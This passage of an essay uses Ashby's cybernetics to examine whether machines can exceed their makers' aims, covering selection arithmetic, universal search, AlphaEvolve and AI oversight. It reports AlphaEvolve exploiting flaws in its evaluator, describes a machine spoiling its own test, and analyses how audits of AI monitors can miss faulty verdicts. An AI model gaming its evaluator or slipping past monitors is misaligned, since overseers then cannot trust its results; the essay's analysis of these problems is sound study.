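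Ashby faced a related regress. If a regulator has to be made by another regulator, the origin of the first one needs explaining. He answered that natural selection has favoured regulators throughout the earth's long history. This explains how chemists came to exist without a designer who first selected them, but it doesn't explain why chemistry is regular enough for them to succeed.

### What is conserved

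Ashby's limit on the total holds in all these cases, and selecting better than chance requires information from some source. So Samuel's statement that nothing comes out which has not been put in is correct if "put in" covers everything that reaches the machine, including what it observes while running, but wrong if it covers only what the maker supplied. The chemist's 3 bits do not limit the machine's 15.6, and the ratio between the two is not constant.

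Samuel's remark about intentions is harder to dismiss. The bacteria determined which compound kept a dish clear, but the chemist decided that the machine should look for a clear dish. If the only compound that passes is a bleach, the machine will stop there even though she wanted a medicine. Ashby's machine could likewise settle on a society that forbids anybody to change jobs.

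## The view that power grows but the aim stays as supplied

Samuel's remark about intentions suggests a milder view than his own, that a machine can select far more than its maker did, but always by a test that somebody gave it. This is an interpretation of Ashby, who never wrote that the aim has to stay fixed. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* he set the aim first and did not change it. "We first select what we want", he wrote of the social problem, and the machine then searches for an organization that fits.

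Three details of the paper support this reading. Ashby counted the choice of conditions as a selection that people make, whose size depends on which other conditions they could have named. He told his readers to distinguish "our problem", designing the machine, from the problem the machine has to solve. He also thought the aim was the easy part, writing that what people want from a social policy is "often simple enough in aim", such as food for a growing population or less friction between countries. He never asked whether the machine could revise the conditions.

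Ashby's later work hints at how he might have answered. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), wrote that Ashby rejected the idea that a machine can change its own organization by itself, since the homeostat's new arrangements came from random resetting. By the same reasoning, a machine that revised its own conditions would need a source for the revision, though this leaves open whether such a source exists.

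### Two societies that pass

Two invented societies show how much Ashby's three conditions leave open.

| Condition | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, under 100,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Violent crimes a week, under 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Minimum family income, over £500 | £520 | £600 |

In the first, people who lose their jobs draw a benefit while they look for work they want. The courts treat an assault by a policeman like any other assault. The state tops up low wages. In the second, a ministry assigns every adult a job and imprisons anyone who refuses, and prisoners do not count as unemployed. A curfew empties the streets, and beatings by the police do not count as crimes. The government deports any family that earns less than £600, so every family left in the country earns at least that much.

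Both societies pass the test, and the second scores better on every measure. The requirement that the society come to rest may also favour the second, which has no elections and locks up its protesters. A free election in the first could bring in a government whose taxes push unemployment above the limit, and the machine would then start changing things again.

The planners could add conditions against deportation and forced labour. Each condition rules out the societies it describes, so the conditions protect the planners only against the horrors they have thought of.

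### What the test leaves to the generator

A little probability shows what decides the rest. Suppose the generator proposes option *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and that *Q* is the total probability of all the options that pass the test. The machine draws options independently until one passes and then accepts it. Its chance of ending with *x* is

*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *Q* if *x* passes, and 0 if it does not

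This is the generator's distribution, restricted to the passing options and scaled up so that the probabilities add to 1. If *x* and *y* both pass, then *p*(*x*)/*p*(*y*) = *q*(*x*)/*q*(*y*). For example, if *x* was three times as likely as *y* before the test, it is still three times as likely afterward, however strict the test is.

The amount of selection follows from the same formula. The test makes every passing option 1/*Q* times as likely as it was, which is a gain of

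log₂(1/*Q*) = −log₂ *Q* bits

When the generator proposes *N* equally likely options and *K* of them pass, *Q* is *K*/*N* and the gain is log₂ *N* − log₂ *K*. This is the fall in variety, which Ashby used to measure selection. The gain depends only on the pass rate, so the machine selects about 10 bits if one option in a thousand passes and about 20 if one in a million does.

Suppose two generators each propose a million possible societies. One combines laws and institutions at random, and the other makes small changes to the existing society.

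| Generator | Number that pass | Selection | Dreadful societies among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random institutions | 1,000 | 10 bits | 900 |
| Small changes | 1,000 | 10 bits | 50 |

The planners use the same test in both rows, and the machine does the same amount of selecting, but the chance of a dreadful society is 90% with one generator and 5% with the other.

The test can still affect a feature that is not among its conditions. If 200,000 of the million random societies are dreadful, the test raises their share from 20% to 90%, because a dreadful society is 36 times as likely as a decent one to meet the three conditions. How common the feature is after the test depends on how often the generator combines it with a pass. The planners would need only 3.3 more bits of selection to get from the 1,000 passing societies to the 100 decent ones, but neither the machine's 10 bits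 nor another 10 of the same kind can replace them. If the planners cut the unemployment limit to 1,000, the test becomes much stricter but may not exclude the second society.

The view needs a small correction, because although the test stays as supplied, the result also depends on the generator, which can favour good outcomes more or less than the test does. If the generator rarely proposes anything dreadful, even a crude test is fairly safe, at least while the generator stays the same.

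The formula assumes independent draws, but a machine attached to a real economy would start each trial where the last one ended, so the chances would change from trial to trial. The test would still not rank the societies that pass it.

### How far a fixed test can go

The strongest argument for this kind of machine is that its power has no limit, provided that somebody can write the test. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test that will confirm any correct solution in a finite number of steps, even if the test may run forever on a wrong one. He considered only tests that can be carried out by a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can follow any step-by-step procedure.

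McCarthy observed that one machine can solve every such problem that has a solution. The test may never finish on a wrong answer, so the machine can't finish testing one answer before starting the next. Instead, it can run the test on the first possible answer for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If a correct answer exists, the machine will reach it and run the test long enough for it to pass. If there is none, the machine searches forever, and no machine can tell in every case whether an answer exists.

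McCarthy said the method is absurdly slow. He compared it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. He thought its main fault was that it had "no concept of partial success", even though it greatly helps a searcher to know when he is close. Ashby's faster methods depended on what this one lacked, a test that can judge part of an answer.

McCarthy also pointed out that no machine can be as quick as every other machine on every problem. A machine that always guesses 7 is very fast when the answer is 7. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin showed how near to this a single machine can come. His universal search runs all possible programs at once and gives short programs more of the time. The programs are strings of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. A program that is *ℓ* bits long gets a share of 1/2^*ℓ* of the running time, and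 with such a code the shares never add up to more than 1. Suppose that some program of length *ℓ* would print a correct answer and confirm it with the test in *t* steps. It will have had its *t* steps by the time the whole search has taken 2^*ℓ* × *t*, so

total steps ≤ 2^*ℓ* × *t*

apart from the overhead of switching between programs. This is true of every program that works, including ones that nobody has thought of. If a single program solves all cases of a problem, the universal search is slower than that program by at most a fixed factor, however large the case.

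The difficulty is the factor, which doubles with each additional bit in the successful program. If that program is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps, or one second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. If the program is 100 bits long, the same computer needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Somebody who knew the first 80 bits of the longer program could supply them and have the answer in a second. Advice about where to look can therefore greatly increase the machine's power without any change to the test.

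The proof makes no assumption about what the test is for. Universal search would work as well on Ashby's three conditions as on a theorem, if a computer could check those conditions in a model of the economy. It would favour answers produced by short, fast programs, and a society that a short program can describe may be one nobody wants to live in.

McCarthy recognized that his method was limited because not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. His example was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers and no way to decide, in a reasonable time, whether the best answer found so far could be improved. Designing a good society is such a problem, although finding a society that meets three numerical conditions may not be. In a 1982 commentary, he said that the idea had not seemed promising even when he wrote the paper, and that he was then spending most of his time on methods that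 used knowledge of facts.

### AlphaEvolve

Language models have since provided much better generators. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, joins a language model to a fixed evaluator. The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, is code that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score. The model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the better ones go back to the model for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) described this method in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and tried it on 67 mathematical problems.

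On most of the problems, the programs searched for an answer instead of constructing one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a computation that quickly tried millions of candidates. This is selection in stages, as in Ashby's example of the personnel manager, except that here a machine chooses the program that does the selecting.

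Better programs are fed back into the model's prompts, so its proposals change during the run, and the restricted-distribution formula describes only one round at a time. The generator also has tendencies that the score does not reward. Georgiev and colleagues suggested that searching among programs favours simple and structured objects, because elegant objects often have short descriptions in code and ugly ones may not. A mathematician benefits from this tendency without including elegance in the score.

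AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the problems, improved on it for several, and fell short on others. One improvement was on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible, here in a finite space with *p*³ points for a prime *p*. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's construction gave a set of at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points. The earlier record had the same first two terms but a less precise third term, so the gain was slight.

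The score covered only certain primes, so a high score doesn't prove anything about the rest. Another AI system, Deep Think, produced a proof of the general formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check line by line. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

Advice made a large difference. For a related family, the Nikodym sets, the record in a plane of *q*² points leaves out roughly *q*√*q* of them when *q* is a perfect square. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. The mathematicians then told the system only that the record size was possible, and it eventually found constructions that matched it. They kept the same aim and gave the generator better information. They also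 reported that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

The same report describes what the mathematicians called a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One kind of flaw arose when a requirement covered infinitely many points and the evaluator checked only some of them. If a function has to be positive everywhere and the code checks only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between two of them passes. The mathematicians could see that such a function was not a solution because they knew what the test was supposed to represent, and they could repair the code.

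They also rewrote tests to make the search easier. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, because it rewarded near misses. McCarthy's method gave no such credit for partial success. In both kinds of repair, people changed the test to fit an aim they already had.

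Recent work has kept this division of labour. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to explore constructions "while keeping the meaning of success fixed". The mathematician still designs scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interprets the results and proves the general theorems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection of problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a program can check. It also reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a longstanding open problem about paths through a network.

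*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the limit much as McCarthy did. A reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for believing a result, but the method works only in subjects that have one, such as algorithms, proofs and code. Ashby wanted his amplifier chiefly for social and economic problems, where no evaluator is reliable by mathematical standards.

### Wiener's warning

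Wiener accepted that machines can surpass their makers, and he worried about their aims for that reason. He noted in 1960 that checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He imagined a learning machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what its owners wanted for their country, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

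Wiener's general warning applies only to machines that people can't interfere with once they have started, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. With such a machine, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Where people can interfere, they may notice a badly chosen purpose and correct it, but Wiener doubted that they would often be quick enough. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

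In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from their son's factory then arrives to tell them that a machine has killed their son and that the company offers £200 in sympathy. Wiener wrote that the magic in such tales is "singularly literal-minded", and he expected automation to be the same. The wish did not mention the son, just as Ashby's conditions did not mention deportation.

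Wiener also explained that people usually get by with vague wishes because they compare each intermediate result with what they expected and can turn back before it is too late. When the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, its designers have to foresee every step. Fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, help only in part. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding because they know that pumps can explode, but such devices do little against a danger that nobody has recognised.

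Ashby's planners could build such a feedback through people by having the machine search a model of society and show them each organization that passes before anybody tries it. With the invented figures for random institutions, one passing society in ten is decent, so the planners would look at about ten on average before finding a decent one, and the machine would search about 10,000 to find those ten. The machine supplies 10 bits of selection and the planners supply the remaining 3.3, without having to write down what makes a society dreadful. This works only if the model shows the features that matter and the planners recognise them in time. The aim still comes from people, though they supply some of it during the search.

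### Requisite variety in arguments about AI oversight

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, have less time to look than Ashby's planners. Several recent writers have turned to the law of requisite variety to say how much supervision is enough. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that human oversight without help "fails mathematically, not managerially". The variety of what agents do grows with the number of agents, tools and permissions, and a person's capacity does not. They conclude that

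human variety × gain ≥ variety of the agents

has to hold at the busiest moment. The gain comes from such things as automatic sorting of cases, summaries, and supervision by other AI systems. As a rough illustration, if one person can review 300 actions a day and the agents take a million, the gain has to be more than 3,300. Telukunta and colleagues add that the better a company gets at deploying agents, the sooner it outruns its oversight. Two hundred agents can interact in 19,900 pairs, and four hundred in 79,800.

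The argument is sound in outline, but one of its formulas sets a requirement that any oversight meets. Telukunta and colleagues also require that the variety of the oversight be at least as great as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the agents. Even an overseer who ignores the agents and tosses a coin meets this requirement, with 1 bit of variety and no reduction in uncertainty. The law of requisite variety concerns the uncertainty that remains, so a useful requirement would set a maximum for that.

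The inequality that includes the gain can also set too high a requirement, because much of what agents do is not a disturbance in Ashby's sense. An agent can word an email in a million ways, but an overseer who only cares whether it contains a customer's bank details has to distinguish just two classes of email. Telukunta and colleagues allow for some of this, since their list of controls includes restricting the tools that each agent can use.

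None of these formulas has a term for what the oversight is meant to achieve. A monitor that blocks whatever would embarrass the company has the same variety as one that blocks the same number of frauds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats variety and goals separately. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Requisite variety is one of its four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

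Chin and colleagues also distinguish the variety a system has from the variety it uses. A heater powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard will not do so if its settings never allow full power. Similarly, a monitor that detects a dangerous action but is permitted only to log it does not count as able to stop it. On their account, an organization that can no longer change its goals has lost part of its control, however well it carries out the old ones.

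### An overseer's account

In a simple case, an overseer writes a policy of 10,000 bits. At the 2 bits a letter that Ashby gave his general's signallers, that is 5,000 letters, or about a thousand words. Her company's agents take a million actions a day, and reviewing each one for a minute would need about 2,080 people working eight hours. She therefore gives the policy to an AI monitor, which allows or blocks each action.

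Suppose the monitor blocks 1% of the actions. Each block picks out a one-in-a-hundred case and is worth −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. Each permission is worth −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits. The average is

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits per action

or about 81,000 bits a day, if the verdicts are independent of each other. The monitor matches the length of the policy in about three hours and passes it nearly three thousand times over in a year. By Ashby's way of counting, this is a large amplification. The additional selection comes from the actions themselves, which the monitor observes, and from whatever the monitor already knows that lets it apply a thousand words to a million cases.

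The overseer can check the monitor without repeating all its work. She draws 300 of the day's million verdicts at random, spends five hours comparing them with the policy and finds no mistakes. If the monitor's true error rate were *e*, the chance of this would be (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when *e* is 0.99%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 wrong verdicts a day, as many as the number of actions the monitor blocks. If 0.5% of the actions break the policy, a faulty monitor that allows everything has an error rate of only 0.5% and a 22% chance of getting through the audit. The overseer would do better to sample blocked and allowed actions separately. Even then, to be confident that no more than 100 forbidden actions a day were getting through, she would have to check nearly 30,000 allowed actions, almost 500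 hours' work. Random samples also provide little information about rare kinds of action. If only 100 of the million actions are transfers to foreign banks, a sample of 300 will usually contain none of them.

More checking can reduce these limits on how well the audit tests the verdicts, but it does not test the policy. Suppose the agents decide claims for a public benefit. The policy requires a decision within a day, payments according to a fixed table, and no disclosure of private records. It does not mention claimants who can't use the online form. The agents reject 2,000 of these people's claims a day, and each rejection meets all three requirements, so the monitor correctly allows it under the policy. The overseer could audit all million verdicts and find no mistake. She might learn of the problem from the claimants' letters, if anybody passes them on. She would then have to decide, without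 help from the policy, whether the policy was wrong.

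## The view that the criterion can itself be improved

The overseer who reads the claimants' letters may rewrite her policy and will probably think the new version better, but to show that it is, she needs a standard for comparing the two. In 1952 Ashby described a chess-playing machine for which such a comparison was easy. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* he held that the machine would have to form its own criteria for judging positions if it was to beat its designer. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists both this article and a talk on the same subject at the 1952 Macy conference, where Bigelow made his objection about random motion.

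### A chess machine with its own valuations

A chess player cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so he looks a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by some valuation. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A machine given its designer's valuation may look further ahead than he can, but it will evaluate positions as he would. Ashby's machine takes its valuations from a random source and plays games using them. It keeps a valuation that wins and breaks up one that loses, much as the homeostat does with its combinations of resistors.

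Ashby was also challenging the Argument from Design, an argument for the existence of God. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Roger Conant, who edited Ashby's collected papers, explains that this argument takes it as self-evident that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. Ashby replied that a machine eventually can if its designer lets it use information from its own experience.

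Suppose a chess machine learns the values of the pieces from experience. It fixes the pawn at 1 and gives the knight, bishop, rook and queen whole numbers from 1 to 16. There are 16⁴ = 65,536 valuations, so picking out the best one takes 16 bits. The machine plays each new valuation against its current one for 100 games, ignoring draws, and adopts the new one if it wins at least 60. A valuation exactly as strong as the current one has a 2.8% chance of passing, and one that wins 60% of its games in the long run has a 54% chance. If the machine tries 1,000 valuations of equal strength, about 28 will pass by luck, but only about one of those would also pass a second match of 100 games.

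If no valuation beats another in more than 60% of games, each result gives the machine at most 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits, so it needs at least 550 games on average to gather its 16 bits. Bigelow's objection doesn't stop the machine from improving, because the information comes from the games and the random source only supplies valuations to try.

Samuel built something close to this for checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, an unweighted list of features that might matter, and what he called "a sense of direction". Conant added that, while he was editing Ashby's papers, a program had beaten the world champion at backgammon.

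DeepMind's program AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no piece values. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues estimated the values implicit in its play as 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. They got different values when they altered the rules.

In all of these machines the working criterion became better than the designer's, while the final criterion, winning, did not change. The final criterion must stay fixed for the improvement to mean anything. Ashby's theorem allows a machine to stop when its test signals "good". If the machine's random changes could also alter the test, some of them would make it signal "good" for every position. If one change in a thousand does this and one in a million produces a valuation that passes the unaltered test, the machine is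 a thousand times as likely to stop because it has spoiled the test as because it has learned to play.

People can do the same thing knowingly. Ashby called "a lowering of standards" a somewhat trivial solution for a regulator that is too small for its task.

### Better judgment or different values

The chess machine provides a test for whether a change of criterion is a change of judgment or of values. The change is one of judgment if some further result could show that the new criterion is better than the old one, and otherwise it is one of values. The result must be something the person cared about before the change. Otherwise every new criterion would count as a change of judgment, since someone who comes to care only about beauty in chess will see that as an improvement.

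A nurse who calls a doctor whenever a patient's temperature rises might start watching their breathing rate instead. Suppose that 50 patients on her ward have collapsed, and that temperature gave warning of 20 collapses and breathing rate of 40, with equally many false alarms. She wanted to prevent collapses all along, and her judgment has improved because the new rule serves that purpose better.

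Now suppose that the owner of a chess machine grows tired of dull victories and comes to value beautiful games more. Her machine wins 80 games in 100, but she finds only 10 of the 100 beautiful. She replaces it with one that wins 55 and plays 40 beautiful games. The change loses her 25 wins by her old standard but gains her 30 beautiful games by her new one. Another thousand games would make these figures more exact, but wouldn't show whether she ought to want more wins or more beautiful games.

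The overseer's case is harder. Suppose she adds a rule that somebody must telephone any claimant who can't use the online form. The share of entitled people who get their money then rises from 90% to 98%, and the average decision takes a day longer. If she always wanted the benefit to reach everybody entitled to it, the rise in payments shows that the new policy is better, and she has improved her judgment. If she wanted quick decisions at low cost and the letters have made her care about something else, her values have changed.

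She may not be able to say which of these happened. She had never thought about people who can't use the form, and everything she wrote and did before the letters arrived fits both accounts. What she would have said if asked earlier probably depends on whether she would have seen the letters or the budget first. The test can't settle cases like this, because it needs an aim that was definite before the change, and she may not have had one.

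A critic might also object that no criterion is final in itself. A chess player may want to win for the prize money, and want the money to buy a house. Winning is then a working criterion, and he could discover that giving chess lessons pays better. The objection is correct, and it means that the test sorts changes only relative to what a particular person wants. But anyone who compares two options has to stop asking for further reasons somewhere, and the reason he stops at is his final criterion for the moment.

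The designer also can't always build his final criterion out of smaller ones. Ashby pointed out that what is good over a series of outcomes doesn't follow from what is good in each, and must be "defined anew". A man who wins on one of three lottery tickets has done well overall, but a man who is acquitted in one of three murder trials has done badly, though each has one good result and two bad ones. The designer of a chess machine faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. A valuation that wins half its games and loses the other half suits a player who needs a spectacular result, while one that draws every game suits a player who only has to avoid defeat.

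### Regulators that make regulators

A machine that learns chess keeps the aim its designer gave it because the score of each game continues to shape the machine. Ashby's account of where regulators come from helps explain how other regulators have come to pursue aims that nobody gave them.

Someone who makes a machine with the wanted properties, rather than one without them, has steered towards a goal in spite of disturbances and so has acted as a regulator. This creates a regress, which Ashby ended with natural selection. Evolution produced some regulators that make further regulators. He thought a scientist would be at most mildly curious about why something that could happen in one stage happens in two. He added in brackets that the second regulator's goal is "of course, distinct from that of the first".

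The remark is weaker than it may look. The maker's goal is to get a working thermostat, and the thermostat's goal is to keep the water between 36° and 37°C. These goals are distinct, but the second serves the first, and Ashby gave no sign of meaning that the second could work against it. He was interested in whether sociologists with only human powers of regulation could build a regulator fit for a whole society.

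A stronger case comes from Ashby's main example of amplification, in which a mammal's genes build a few basic regulators that go on to shape its cerebral cortex. Ashby noted that these regulators start work at birth, but their work brings the animal no immediate advantage. A baby's babbling, for instance, brings it no food, but it trains the speech that the child will use for the rest of its life.

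Genes could specify only a small part of an adult brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits. The adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells. At one bit per connection, a full description would be about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Most of the detail has to come from elsewhere, including much of the detail of what a person wants. Nobody's genes specify a liking for chess, for example, so the environment supplies aims as well as skill.

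Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Human genes help to build brains that pursue food, company, sex and comfort, which used to lead fairly reliably to children. People then invented contraceptives. The United Nations put the world's average fertility at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and in more than half of all countries it is too low to keep the population steady without immigration. Human brains have far more power of regulation than genes do, and people have used some of it to have fewer children than they could.

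This is a counterexample to the idea that every amplifier must keep the aim of whatever set it up, though natural selection has an aim only in a loose sense. In aphorisms published by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby called a species "fundamentally aimless" and wrote that it finds its goals as it goes along. He also wrote that its goals are what natural selection has driven it to. Together, the aphorisms suggest that nobody chose these goals or was disappointed when they changed.

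The homeostat shows how an aim can survive from one regulator to the next. Ashby treated the part with the switches as the first regulator, and the settled needles and their connections as the second. If a later disturbance drives the needles from the centre and they can't return, the switches start moving again. The first regulator remains attached to the second and corrects it within seconds. Natural selection corrects a brain only by affecting how many descendants its owner leaves, which takes generations, whereas people can adopt a new habit in a year. An aim is likely to last if its source keeps correcting the new regulator faster than the regulator can change.

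The case doesn't show that criteria improve. Contraception is a failure if judged by copies of genes, but one of the great successes if judged by what people want for themselves and their children. Each judgment is correct by its own standard, and counting births can't show which standard is better. By the test above, the step from genes to brains brought a change of values as well as an enormous gain in judgment.

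### Revising a final criterion

Ashby argued that a machine cannot by itself change its organization from bad to good, which bears on whether a regulator could improve its own final criterion. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he described a machine by a mapping *f* that takes each state to the next. Suppose the machine follows *f* in some states and another mapping, *g*, in others. Then a single mapping *h* covers both cases, and the machine has followed *h* all along. A real change of mapping has to come from something outside the set of states. Berrisford, in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's conclusion that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense", and that a machine can appear to be self-organizing only if it is coupled to another machine.

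The chess machine improves its valuations because it is coupled to games of chess. To improve its final criterion in the same way, it would need to be coupled to a source that distinguishes good final criteria from bad ones. But that source would provide a further result by which to judge the criterion, so the criterion would not have been final. Those who think values can improve have proposed several such sources.

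In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described a way to revise moral principles and particular moral judgments together, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person begins with the judgments she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake, such as that racial discrimination is unjust. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever she finds less convincing, and she repeats this until her principles and judgments agree.

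Suppose a farmer believes that it is wrong to make animals suffer badly for a small gain, that small cages make hens suffer badly for a small gain, and that keeping hens in small cages is not wrong. These beliefs are inconsistent. Her second belief is largely factual, and studies of how hens behave in cages could show that it is mistaken. If the studies confirm it, she can make her views consistent by deciding either that the cages are wrong or that the suffering of hens matters less than she thought.

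Consistency is an improvement, since her old views both permitted and forbade the cages. But if she has ten separate conflicts of this kind, with two ways to settle each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent sets of views, and consistency alone leaves 10 bits of selection still to make. Which set she ends up with depends on what she found most convincing at the start, much as the outcome of Ashby's social machine depends on the generator when many societies pass the test. Defenders of Rawls's method answer that she should also weigh rival moral theories and the arguments for them, which rules out some of the 1,024 sets. Rawls did not claim that everybody would reach the same equilibrium.

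### Extrapolated wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B helps Fred more by giving him box B.

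Yudkowsky saw that this becomes harder as the extrapolation goes further, and he named three measures of the difficulty. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. With Fred and the boxes, all three are close to zero. They would be much larger for what Fred would want after a thousand years of thought. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and are reasonably clear, and to hold back otherwise.

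His formula mixes judgment and values. Knowing more is a matter of judgment, since the diamond shows whether Fred chose well. Being more the person one wishes to be looks like a matter of values, but a further result may exist here too. A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes. If he loses the craving, his wants have changed in a way he would have called an improvement beforehand. So people can improve some of their values by a standard they already hold. Here that standard is the smoker's wish about his own wants, and nothing in the example shows that this wish has improved.

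Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines a general version of this idea, the popular view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. Carlsmith had held something like this view as his best guess, but he found three difficulties with it. A person has to decide which idealized version counts by using the very values that version was supposed to correct. There are many candidates, and they may disagree. The view also makes a person passive, as if finding out what to care about meant predicting what some other being would say.

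One idealized version of the farmer might spend ten years living among hens, and another might spend ten years among families who can barely afford eggs. Both would know all the facts and think clearly, but they may still disagree about the cages because they came to care about different things. Giving both versions both experiences does not remove the difficulty, since the order may matter. A scheme like Paul Christiano's, in which a person reasons with the help of many AI assistants, would not remove it either, because someone would first have to choose that scheme over others.

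Supporters of idealization can reply that this is partly an empirical matter. If nearly every reasonable way of idealizing the farmer ended with her opposing the cages, it would hardly matter which one she trusted, and she could treat the agreement as a reason to change her mind now. Carlsmith allowed that strong enough assumptions about convergence would help. Without them, he thought, two modest claims still hold. People can make errors of judgment about how to get what they already value, and they can choose to treat the conclusions of some process or some wiser version of themselves as authoritative. In the second case, the authority of the idealized values depends on a choice by the person as she is.

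Nobody has measured how far people's idealized values would converge, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly. The way people's views change when they learn more or deliberate together provides some indirect evidence, but a few hours or years of deliberation may be a poor guide to where the full process would end, since nobody has carried it out.

### A standard beyond anybody's wishes

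Moral realists have a simpler answer, that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants, so a person's final criterion can be mistaken in the same sense as her belief about where the diamond is. If they are right, a correct change of final criterion would count as better judgment under the test, because a further standard could in principle show that the change was better.

The strongest support for this view comes from cases such as the abolition of slavery. Most people think that societies which abolished slavery corrected a mistake, and "we now prefer something else" seems an inadequate description of the change. But a sense of progress is weak evidence by itself, because people would have it even if values had drifted at random. Suppose that a society's values move one unit in a random direction every generation. The typical distance between today's values and those of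 *k* generations ago is then √*k* units, which is 10 units for a hundred generations, 5 for twenty-five and 1 for one. People who judged their ancestors by today's values would therefore see them getting steadily closer to being right.

A realist can reply that the history of abolition doesn't look like random drift. Abolitionists gave arguments and spread the testimony of former slaves. Their opponents often relied on false claims about the enslaved, and some people changed their minds when they learned the facts. This shows that much of the change was an improvement in judgment, but not that all of it was, or that there is a moral truth behind the rest, since anti-realists also allow that people can correct factual errors and apply their principles more consistently.

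Ashby's 1962 paper seems to support the opposite view. He held that an organization is good only relative to a given environment or criterion, never in an absolute sense. Even memory is not always an advantage. His example was pre-baiting, a method of poisoning rats in which wholesome food appears in the same place for three days and poisoned food on the fourth. A rat that remembers the first three days eats its fill and dies, while a rat without memory remains cautious and survives. An aphorism in the Cybernetics Society's collection applies the same idea to people, advising against hiring an Englishman who has spent thirty years learning to drive on the left to drive the President.

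In these examples, Ashby varied the environment but kept the final criterion the same, which was that the rat should live and the President should arrive. The examples therefore show only that no working criterion is best everywhere, which a moral realist can accept. A dose that cures an adult may kill a baby, but there is still a fact about which dose is right for each patient. To show that final criteria are relative too, Ashby would need a case in which two of them conflict and nothing could settle the conflict. The poisoner and the rat are closer to such a case, since the arrangement that is good for one is bad for the other, but a realist could still say that one's interests matter more.

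Ashby remarked that a species' goals are whatever natural selection has driven it to pursue, which creates a more serious problem for realism. The philosopher Sharon Street developed this point in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People value their children's survival, for example, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If moral truths exist independently of these attitudes, either selection pushed people towards the truths by accident, which would be a remarkable coincidence, or it favoured people who could perceive them. Street argued that the second explanation is poor science, because caring for one's children leads to more descendants whether or not it is morally right.

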